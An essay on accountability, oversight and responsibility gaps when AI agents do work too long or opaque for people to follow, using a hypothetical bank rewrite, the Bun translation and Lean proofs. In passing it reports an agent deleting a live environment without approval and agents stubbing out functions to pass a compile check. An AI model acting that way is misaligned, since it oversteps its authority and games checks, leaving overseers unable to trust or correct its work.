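# Accountability and oversight when AI systems do work that humans cannot follow

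## What accountability requires and why AI agents strain it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. Organisations now use agents to write software, advise patients and draft legal documents, often with little supervision during the work. Some of this work is too long, too fast or too specialised for any person to follow step by step, and some leaves records that are hard to read. When the work goes wrong, the people harmed will want someone to explain what happened. Accountability concerns who has to give that explanation, to whom, and what consequences can follow.

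Many writers on AI use a definition of accountability that scholars of government developed long before AI agents existed. Its requirements are demanding, and there is a simple argument that work no human can follow cannot meet them.

### Actor and forum

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they owned, and his agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, recalls this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and notes that citizens now expect those who govern them to give the account. He also thought the word had lost much of its use for analysis because people applied it to almost anything they approved of in public life, until it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

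He therefore defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor, whose conduct is in question, and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a manager, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

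In practice this happens in stages. The actor first informs the forum about its conduct and, after a failure, gives its reasons. The forum then questions the actor and may challenge the information or the conduct. Next it passes judgement, for instance by approving the annual accounts or condemning a policy. Consequences include a fine, a minister's resignation or bad publicity. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition, since an actor who reports and debates has arguably already been accountable. Bovens includes them because he thinks an actor who cannot be sanctioned is only volunteering information. However, he avoids the word "sanction" in his definition because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still get a wrong put right.

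A disciplinary tribunal hearing a case of medical error fits the definition well. The doctor explains the treatment, and the tribunal compares it with professional standards and can penalise the doctor. *LAAF* (2026), a framework that adapts Bovens's idea to software built on language models, lists such standards as a separate element. This seems sensible, because a forum needs something to judge conduct against.

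Publishing information is not accountability under this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation publishes. The same applies to the logs of AI systems. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping around algorithms, says that records support accountability where they help an actor give an account to a forum.

Large organisations complicate accountability. An actor may face several forums at once, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. So many people may also have contributed to a decision that no outsider can tell who did what, which is the problem of many hands. Forums can respond to the second problem in several ways. A court can hold the organisation itself to account without establishing each official's role. A parliament can summon the minister, who answers for all subordinates and deals with them internally.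 A forum can also make any member answer for the whole organisation, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair, or try to assess each person's own contribution.

When software does the work, it is not obvious who the actor is. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the test to AI itself and concludes that too much AI fails it, because people cannot question the AI, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. Others look to the humans involved. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) treats the providers and users of a system as the actors, and *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) argues that AI systems have no legal capacity to answer for anything. Treating humans as the actors is the workable approach for a court or regulator, but it means that people must explain work they did not do.

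### Responsibility, liability and oversight

Writers on AI differ on how to distinguish accountability from related concepts such as liability and responsibility. Constantino notes that the European Union's AI Act does not define accountability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as part of accountability and uses "responsibility" only for duties set out in advance.

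Philosophers more often use "responsibility" to mean a connection between a person and an outcome that makes praise or blame fitting. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window is responsible for the damage even if no one ever asks about it. A person can also owe an account without being to blame. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports Helen Nissenbaum's view that people may have to answer for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done.

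Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise remedy it. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong guidance about bereavement fares. The airline refused to honour the guidance, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that a company is liable for all the information on its website, regardless of its source, and awarded Moffatt C$812. Applying that rule does not require finding out how the chatbot arrived at its answer.

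Oversight means watching a system before or while it acts, with the power to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on monitoring and intervening, and its examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. The overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked such a person. From 2016 the government automatically compared welfare recipients' records with their tax assessments, and the system raised a debt against anyone who could not prove its calculation wrong. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and, in Constantino's account, faulted the government for relying blindly on the system, with no human check on its accuracy.

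Oversight mostly comes before harm and accountability after it, though Gaube and colleagues also count it as oversight when people study a system's errors over weeks and have it retrained.

### How an agent works and what record it leaves

A language model is a program that continues text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No programmer writes the rules behind those probabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train the model on an immense number of examples, from which it develops its own internal features, and then refine it, partly by rewarding good outputs.

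Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" at once and then defended the answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Anyone who later has to reconstruct what a model did will naturally turn to this text, but the example does not show how well the text matches the computation that produced the answer.

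Developers turn a model into an agent by putting it inside a control program called the harness. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to make the bank transfer she emailed Alice about. The harness passes this request to the model. The model then produces a tool call, which is a series of tokens that names a tool and what to do with it, perhaps a search of the user's email. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model has produced the transfer instruction and then a signal that the task is complete. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), a survey of research agents, describes the cycle as thought, action and observation. A long task can require a great many cycles.

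An agent's transcript is the stored record of what it read, wrote and did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the agent has finished. A transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but a reviewer has to check the database to find out whether a reservation exists.

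Agents also work in teams. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives delegating tasks to other agents as an example of what an agent does. Typically, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a human's request among sub-agents, which may pass work on again or call tools themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent in the middle of the chain may shorten or drop the original request. Nobody can then connect the final action with anything a human asked for, even if every agent has a valid identity. In an industry survey that the paper cites, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor everywhere they used agents, which is low for something so basic, though the survey may not be representative.

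### The payments case

In a hypothetical case, a bank wants to replace the old software that settles its customers' payments, and gives the job to a team of AI agents. An orchestrator divides the old program into parts, assigns each part to a sub-agent to rewrite, and sets other agents to test the results. The agents exchange thousands of messages and increasingly use their own abbreviations, much as some real systems reportedly have. The bank stores all the messages. One engineer looks over the finished software, sees that it has passed its tests, and approves it. Six weeks later, some customers turn out to have been underpaid.

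The customers want their money and probably an explanation. The regulator wants to know whether the fault could recur, and the board wants to know how far it extends. The engineer, the managers who decided to use agents, the company that supplied the model, and the agents themselves all played a part in producing the software, though no forum can usefully summon the agents. The regulator can avoid working out who was responsible for what by holding the bank itself to account. But the bank must still send someone to explain, and that person has to rely on a pile of transcripts in unfamiliar shorthand and a colleague who saw little of the work as it happened.

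*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the roles humans play in running AI systems, argues that a person who does little more than rubber-stamp automated outputs does not provide meaningful oversight, even if the process formally includes that person. Whether the engineer did more than rubber-stamp the agents' outputs depends on what one person could realistically examine. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives some reason to doubt that one person could examine enough. An AI system needs few resources to produce one more output, but properly reviewing one disputed case still takes human attention. Agents also combine decisions that people used to make one at a time, so the chance to intervene may have passed before anyone sees the result.

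Real failures have had some of these features. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in one of its cloud services. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. According to Medsker and Virmani, it did this without seeking approval or alerting an engineer. Amazon attributed the outage to user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Those permissions explain how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did.

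### The argument for an accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when someone owes an account but no one can give it, or no one can judge it. Lechterman sets two conditions for accountability. The parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and those who owe the account must be able to provide it. In the payments case the terms are fairly clear, since a bank should pay its customers what it owes them. The doubt is about ability, and it can take the form of an argument:

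1. Being accountable for a task requires that someone can give an account of it that a forum can judge.
2. Giving or judging that account requires that some human can follow the task.
3. No human can follow some tasks that AI systems now perform.
4. So no one can be fully accountable for those tasks.

Premise 1 restates Bovens's stages of explanation and judgement. Premise 2 goes beyond his definition. It says that an account of a task is adequate only if someone follows the task, meaning that they know what happened at each step and why, well enough to notice a mistake. That person need not be the engineer or the regulator; one competent expert whom either could call on is enough. Premise 3 is a factual claim about present systems, and it could be true of the payments rewrite but false of a shorter job.

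The word "fully" in this conclusion leaves room for partial accounts. The bank can still explain why it used agents, what tests it ran and who signed off. The conclusion also does not affect liability, because the bank can owe its customers the missing money even if nobody ever learns what went wrong. And it does not imply that no one is to blame, which is a separate claim that philosophers call a responsibility gap.

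Earlier, Busuioc had also found problems at the information and explanation stages, but in systems that gave officials a single score or prediction. One was COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimated for US courts how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Its maker did not disclose its method. With more complex models, disclosure might not have helped much, since even a system's engineers may be unable to tell which inputs drove a result. Agents add the problem of length, because each step in a transcript may make sense on its own while the whole is more than anyone can take in.

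Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach a related conclusion mathematically. They consider groups in which humans and AI agents act together, and set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals. Each individual answers only for outcomes it helped to cause, and only as far as it could foresee them. Someone must carry a more than trivial share, and the shares must add up to the whole. They prove that no scheme can meet all four conditions once the AI agents are autonomous enough and humans and agents influence one another in a loop. More transparency or auditing does not help while autonomy stays at that level. The proof holds only within their formal model, as they acknowledge, and one of its conditions ties responsibility to foresight. The numbered argument is instead about what people can understand afterwards, so whether it succeeds depends largely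 on what following a task involves and whether giving an account requires it.

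## What it means to follow a task, and when checking the result is enough

An overseer can see the record of a task, check its result or even redo the work without following the task, though it is easy to confuse these abilities with following. The bank in the payments case can see the record because it stored every message, but that is little use to a reader who does not understand the messages. The bank can also check the result without a transcript, by comparing what each customer received with what the contract promised. It could even pay programmers to rewrite the old software by hand. Its staff would then understand the new software, but the bank still would not know what the agents had done.

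People often have one of the abilities to do a task, follow it, or check its result without having the others. A chess commentator may follow a game she could never have played, and anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a completed puzzle without knowing how the solver got there.

Understanding also comes in degrees. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computation different problems require, recalls working through a difficult handwritten proof as a graduate student in 1985 until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none to give. He could probably have caught an error, which is what an overseer most needs to do, but he could not have explained why the proof took that route rather than another. A forum may well ask for that explanation after a failure.

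### Why people cannot follow

Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that bear on whether to trust the result) at that time. He called it essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. "No human can follow this task" could therefore mean that nobody has the time to follow it, which money can solve, or that nobody ever could.

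Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep their methods secret, most people cannot read code, and a trained model may work in ways that don't match reasoning a person would recognise, so even an expert with full access may be unable to follow it.

With agents, volume and speed are often greater obstacles than secrecy, since the organisation that owes the explanation may hold the whole transcript. A reader might understand any page of it but be unable to read it all in time, in which case more readers would help. If the obstacle is missing expertise, the bank needs a different reader, perhaps someone who knows both the settlement rules and the old programming language. Neither remedy helps when the mechanism is opaque, because someone can understand every message an agent wrote and still not know what in the model's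 calculations produced it. Even an expert with plenty of time may be unable to follow an unfamiliar form of expression, such as the agents' shorthand in the payments case, though a glossary may help.

Ordinary bad writing can have the same effect as shorthand. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband reports in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. To find out what it claimed about one central construction, she asked a model, which put the answer together from statements all over the paper.

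### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the work took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in the project looking good, though he is frank about what went wrong.

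Nobody could have read that much code in the time. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, Jason Cohen (2006) found that reviewers at the technology company Cisco caught defects best when they read fewer than about 300 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year, to read 535,000 lines. The Rust version added about 1.01 million lines, which would take nearly 3,400 hours to read. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough to take a careful reader more than four hours.

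In Humphreys's terms, the translation was opaque but not essentially opaque, because 20 reviewers could have read the new code in about a month. But each reviewer would have known only a twentieth of it, and the reading would have taken a lot of labour. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand. If each engineer worked 1,800 hours, carefully reading the agents' version would have taken more than 60% as much labour as translating the code by hand.

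Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun already had a large test suite, written in a third language, so he could run the same tests on the old and new versions. On one type of computer, the suite compared what the program did with what it should have done about 1.39 million times. He merged the new code only once every test passed on all six platforms. He also read a lot of the new code side by side with the original, and checked that the AI reviewers he had set up were catching real discrepancies.

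Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents put an instruction inside a Rust check that runs only in the debugging version, so the released version left out the instruction and a feature stopped working. In another, a placeholder value lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Sumner lists 128 older bugs that the new version fixes, and 19 faults is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only the faults that somebody noticed.

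A test can catch only the kind of failure that somebody wrote it to catch. A worker can also satisfy a check without doing the work. At one stage, Sumner's agents were told to get the code to compile and replaced troublesome functions with empty ones, until he changed their instructions. In a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark describes in *Import AI 472*, an automatic grader accepted AI agents' answers that were not genuine proofs.

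The bank in the payments case was in a weaker position than Sumner, because its agents tested their own team's work. If the agents that wrote the tests misread a settlement rule in the same way as the agents that wrote the code, every test would pass. The bank could have run the old and new programs on the same payments and compared the amounts. It can still do this after the failure if it kept the old program. The comparison would show which customers lost money and how much, and it would point an engineer to the part of the code to read. The engineer could then explain the fault by following perhaps a few hundred lines instead of the whole project. To find out why the agents wrote those lines, someone would have to go back to the transcript.

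Before agents, an organisation usually gained this understanding without separate effort. Jessica Kerr, in a talk that Fowler summarises in *Fragments* (2026), distinguishes knowledge gained by making something from knowledge gained by testing it. Programmers gain the first kind as they write a system. An agent loses it when the text it was working with is gone, and the people who assigned the task never had it. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Willison (2026), makes a similar point about teams. Changing a colleague's code used to require reading it and asking questions, and some of that slow work gave the team a shared understanding of the system. Agents remove the delay, but the team also loses that understanding unless it finds another way to build it.

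### Proofs that a computer has checked

For some work, checking the result is enough. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in a form that a computer can verify. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a person or a model writes a statement followed by a proof, and the program accepts the proof only if every step obeys fixed logical rules. The check is the same regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it.

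On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, each product multiplies one number from every row and column. The permanent adds up all the products, while the determinant gives half of them a minus sign first. A 20-by-20 grid has more than two quintillion products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The conjecture implies that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

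VP contains the families of polynomials that can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications no greater than some fixed power of the input size. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is among its hardest members. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid requires at least about $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations, for some constant *c*. No fixed power $n^k$ is enough, because $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$ and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \log n$ for every *k*.

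Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages, with about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. The company released it before any mathematician had checked it. The theorem was nevertheless established, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that Lean certifies such proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of another theorem in 2016 and had hoped to prove the full version himself, reasons similarly in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He presumes that OpenAI's proof of the full version is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, and adds that he will need time to digest it.

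People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what it was meant to say. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than two. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because its definition of whole numbers includes zero, and zero plus zero is zero. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but a different mistake could produce a statement that is true and much easier to prove than the intended one.

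An expert can spot the Fermat mistake at once, but other statements depend on a great many definitions. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, the file with the statement drew on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem says. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all of the important ones. A reader also has to check which theorem the code proves. For about 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

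Still, reading 5,600 lines is far easier than reading 250,000. With a proof checker, people need to understand only the statement and its definitions instead of the whole argument. They also need the checker to be reliable, but it is a single program that everyone uses.

This is a counterexample to premise 2, which says that people can give or judge an account of a task only if some human can follow it. If someone challenges the theorem, Anthropic can point to the statement and the code, and the challenger can run the checker. A forum of mathematicians can judge that answer even though nobody has followed the proof. The premise should be weakened to say that someone must be able either to follow the task or to check the result well enough to answer whatever the forum is entitled to ask.

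Mathematics is unusually well suited to checking only the result, because the people judging a proof mostly want to know whether the theorem is true. They may be curious about how the model found the proof, but they don't need to know that to judge it. Mathematicians also want insight, but that can come later. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) discusses the complaint that AI-written proofs provide none. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) reports that experts have already worked through and understood an AI-written proof about the limits of quantum computers.

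In most other work, the forum also cares how the agent got its result. Suppose the payments software had made every payment correctly, but an agent had copied customers' records to an outside website to test it. The bank would still have a great deal to explain, and checking the result would not reveal the copying.

### Work that no test can settle

Policy advice is hard to check for another reason. A minister who takes an AI system's advice on pensions may wait ten years for the effects, which will be mixed with the effects of other events, and nobody will see what different advice would have done. The same is true of much business strategy and of the choice of a research direction. The minister can judge the advice only by the reasons for it, so premise 2 still largely applies in these cases.

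The best evidence on how long a task AI systems can complete comes mostly from checkable work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take over tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it needed longer ones. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

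A horizon of 27 hours describes how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs or how long a reviewer would need. A model fails half the tasks at its horizon, so anyone who uses it for tasks of that length must be able to tell good results from bad ones. This may take minutes if the answers are checkable, but otherwise a reviewer may have to reconstruct reasoning that would take a person more than three working days.

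METR also found capabilities harder to measure as models improved, partly because some important research tasks have no answer key. In one such task, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems. Its own staff judged the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR could say this only because it had experts who could assess the work themselves. If models come to outperform those experts at designing tests, it will be less clear whose judgement should count.

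The economist Christian Catalini thinks this division will matter more and more. In an article that Fowler discusses, he argues that AI has made it much cheaper to produce things but not to verify them, and that the important boundary is now between work that people can measure and work that they cannot. Lean and existing test suites are exceptions to his claim about verification, but the claim seems right for matters of judgement. Fowler worries that organisations will rely on incomplete measurements, which improve for a while and hide problems that take longer to appear.

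### Surgeons, aspirin and independent peers

This may look like a double standard, since patients do not follow what their surgeons do, and people cross bridges without checking the engineers' calculations. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people often ask more of algorithms than of one another. Nobody can trace a judge's decision through the judge's brain, and the reasons people sincerely give may leave out biases they are unaware of. The law generally accepts reasons expressed as beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues think it should require no more of machines.

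In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex London (2019) argues that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability should often count for more than an explanation. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

Both arguments show only that accountability cannot require an account of the physical mechanism behind each decision, since no human could then be accountable for anything. But premise 2 requires only that somebody can follow the work, and in surgery that can be another surgeon rather than the patient. When an operation goes wrong, a second surgeon who has performed the same operation can read the notes and scans, ask why the first surgeon cut where she did, and tell a tribunal whether a competent colleague would have done the same. The second surgeon need not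 work for the same hospital. Such independent peers make it reasonable for everyone else to trust experts they cannot follow.

Peers do not check everything. Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated proofs and trusted their authors and "others who hopefully have read the paper". Such trust can pass through many people and still be sound if someone among them has read the proof. When AI agents do the work, there may be no such person. Other AI models can criticise the work, but they are imperfect substitutes for independent peers. The mathematician Najib Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three other models to attack. Their objections often save him time, but he explains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that their agreement does not establish that an argument is correct, partly because their errors are not independent.

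London's examples suggest when a track record can take the place of peers. Doctors gave the same drug to very large numbers of similar patients, and people other than the manufacturer could see how the patients fared. The drug also stayed the same. A company may replace its AI model within months, and the old model's record may be of little use in predicting how the new one will perform.

The number of cases checked matters more than people tend to expect. If a system fails with probability *p* in each case, the chance that it handles *n* cases without failing is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 similar cases without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one in a thousand. Thirty good pieces of policy advice would rule out only a failure rate above about one in ten, even if someone could tell that all thirty were good.

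In the payments case, the new software could build a track record of thousands of payments in a day if someone compared them with what the customers were owed. Apparently nobody did so for six weeks. Rare kinds of payment would need to be counted separately, because the bank can learn little from a million ordinary transfers about how the program treats an unusual contract. The bank has only one case from which to judge the agents' skill at replacing a settlement system.

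## Who answers for harm that no one could foresee

The bank in the payments case had almost no record it could use to predict how its agents would fail. If nobody at the bank could have known that some customers would receive too little, it may seem unfair to blame anyone there. This is the responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it. It often occurs with an accountability gap, because people who cannot follow a task struggle to foresee how it will go wrong and may be unable to tell afterwards whether anyone was at fault.

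### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and whoever runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead, because normal use gives the owner no control over explosions.

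Control in this sense requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives based on them. Programmers used to have it, because they wrote every line and could explain the program to an observer who could follow and check the explanation. Matthias thinks that learning machines take this control away from everyone involved. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since it left the factory. A more careful programmer could not have prevented every such mistake either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

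The argument has three premises. People are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. The makers and users of learning machines cannot control or foresee some of what those machines do. The machines themselves cannot be responsible. It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm. Matthias largely assumes the premise about machines, but Robert Sparrow defended it in *Killer Robots* (2007), an article on autonomous weapons. He argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we cannot punish a machine because it cannot suffer.

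The argument does not fit today's agents perfectly, because most language models do not keep learning while they work. The model behind the bank's agents did not change during the project, but no programmer wrote the rules it followed. Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them, and the engineer who approved the payments software faced both problems.

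### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four problems, a gap in culpability, or blame for wrongdoing. This gap opens when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse because none of them could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. Their example is a crash involving an automated driving system, to which the driver, the car maker, two software companies, the other motorists whose data the system uses and several public agencies may all have contributed.

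Moral accountability here means people's ability to explain their reasons to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to tell a patient why she made a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody has done anything wrong. Public accountability, as Bovens defined it, is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A manager may fail in it because he sincerely believes that users' privacy is somebody else's concern. Soldiers may fail in it because, although they know the law, they lack the training or the nerve to resist pressure to use a new weapon unlawfully.

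The moral accountability gap comes most directly from not being able to follow a task. The doctor cannot give the patient reasons for the diagnosis because she cannot see what led to it. Public accountability can fail in the same way, but it can also fail when the work is easy to follow. When a government automates welfare decisions, discretion moves from caseworkers who meet claimants to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors that will not disclose how their systems work. Disclosure alone might solve that problem.

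Culpability depends on what people could have known beforehand. Even a perfect reconstruction of the payments failure might show only that everybody had acted reasonably. The bank could then give a full account of the failure, but nobody would be to blame. Gaps in active responsibility are mostly failures of training, motivation and management, though people probably find it easier to neglect the effects of a system they do not understand.

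### When ignorance is no excuse

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which causes blindness. The doctor was unaware of the danger only because they had not kept up with the medical journals. Philosophers disagree about whether such a doctor is to blame for the blindness or just for neglecting the journals, but on either view the doctor did something wrong.

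Using agents whose work nobody can follow may be a fault of the same kind. The bank did not know that the software would underpay customers, but it could have found out by comparing the new program with the old one. The customers can therefore blame the bank for exposing them to errors without setting up a good way to notice them, even if nobody could have predicted this particular error.

Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's delay. He also thinks there may be no safer system to choose, since simple programs cannot do many of the tasks modern societies want done. This is more plausible for a Mars rover than for the bank, which already had software that worked.

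Matthias's reply to statistical foresight is less convincing. He says that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. But people do not usually need to foresee a particular harm to be blameworthy for it. A driver who texts at the wheel does not know which pedestrian she might hit, or whether she will hit anyone, but we blame her because she knew what kind of risk she was taking. Matthias also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer, whose designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms. They must have expected it to tell some healthy patients that they had cancer. Accepting those errors may have been justified where no experienced pathologist was available, but it is odd to call them unforeseeable.

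Careful users are harder to blame. Suppose the bank had compared the two programs for months and introduced the new one gradually, but had still underpaid the holders of one very unusual type of contract. In a reply to Matthias that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept some AI failures on similar terms, provided that the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are tolerable, but they object that nobody has yet established what reasonable care for AI involves, so the comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Bridge engineers have long-established design codes, while a bank replacing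 its payments software with agents has much less guidance and could disagree with its critics in good faith about whether two months of comparison were enough.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, and that enough of them remain possible when AI causes harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in the gap to say exactly when it occurs and why anyone should worry about it.

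The challenge to say when a responsibility gap occurs is hard to meet for current agents. Somebody usually decided to use the system, knew that such systems make mistakes, and chose how much checking to pay for. That person either took an unreasonable risk and is to blame, or took a reasonable one that turned out badly, as people did long before AI. Tigard's position helps the underpaid customers less, because asking the bank for its reasons achieves little if nobody knows why the agents wrote what they did.

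Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that people who can regularly escape blame will take less care, and they mention John Danaher's concern that angry victims may look for a scapegoat. The incentive problem seems manageable because the law can make a company pay for harm without blaming anyone. Scapegoating is harder to deal with because payment may not satisfy people who want someone to blame.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

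In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed closing the responsibility gap by having a senior military commander accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Maximilian Kiener objects that accepting blame does not make anyone blameworthy. A commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she volunteered for it, and it is a mistake to blame one who was not at fault, even if she is willing.

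Kiener thinks that people can make themselves answerable for such harm, much as a patient permits an operation by consenting to it. They can do this after the harm as well as before it. He distinguishes being answerable from being liable to blame or punishment, which would still require a fault.

Trystan Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that computing professionals are morally required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. This is a kind of vicarious responsibility. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, most parents will apologise and offer to pay, and it would not be enough for them to explain that they were at work at the time. The argument applies most naturally to the company that built the model in the payments case, and much less to the engineer, who neither designed the agents nor chose to use them.

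A director of the bank could take responsibility in Kiener's sense at the next board meeting. The customers would then know who owes them an explanation, which is useful. But the director would still have to find that explanation, and taking responsibility would not make the transcript any easier to understand.

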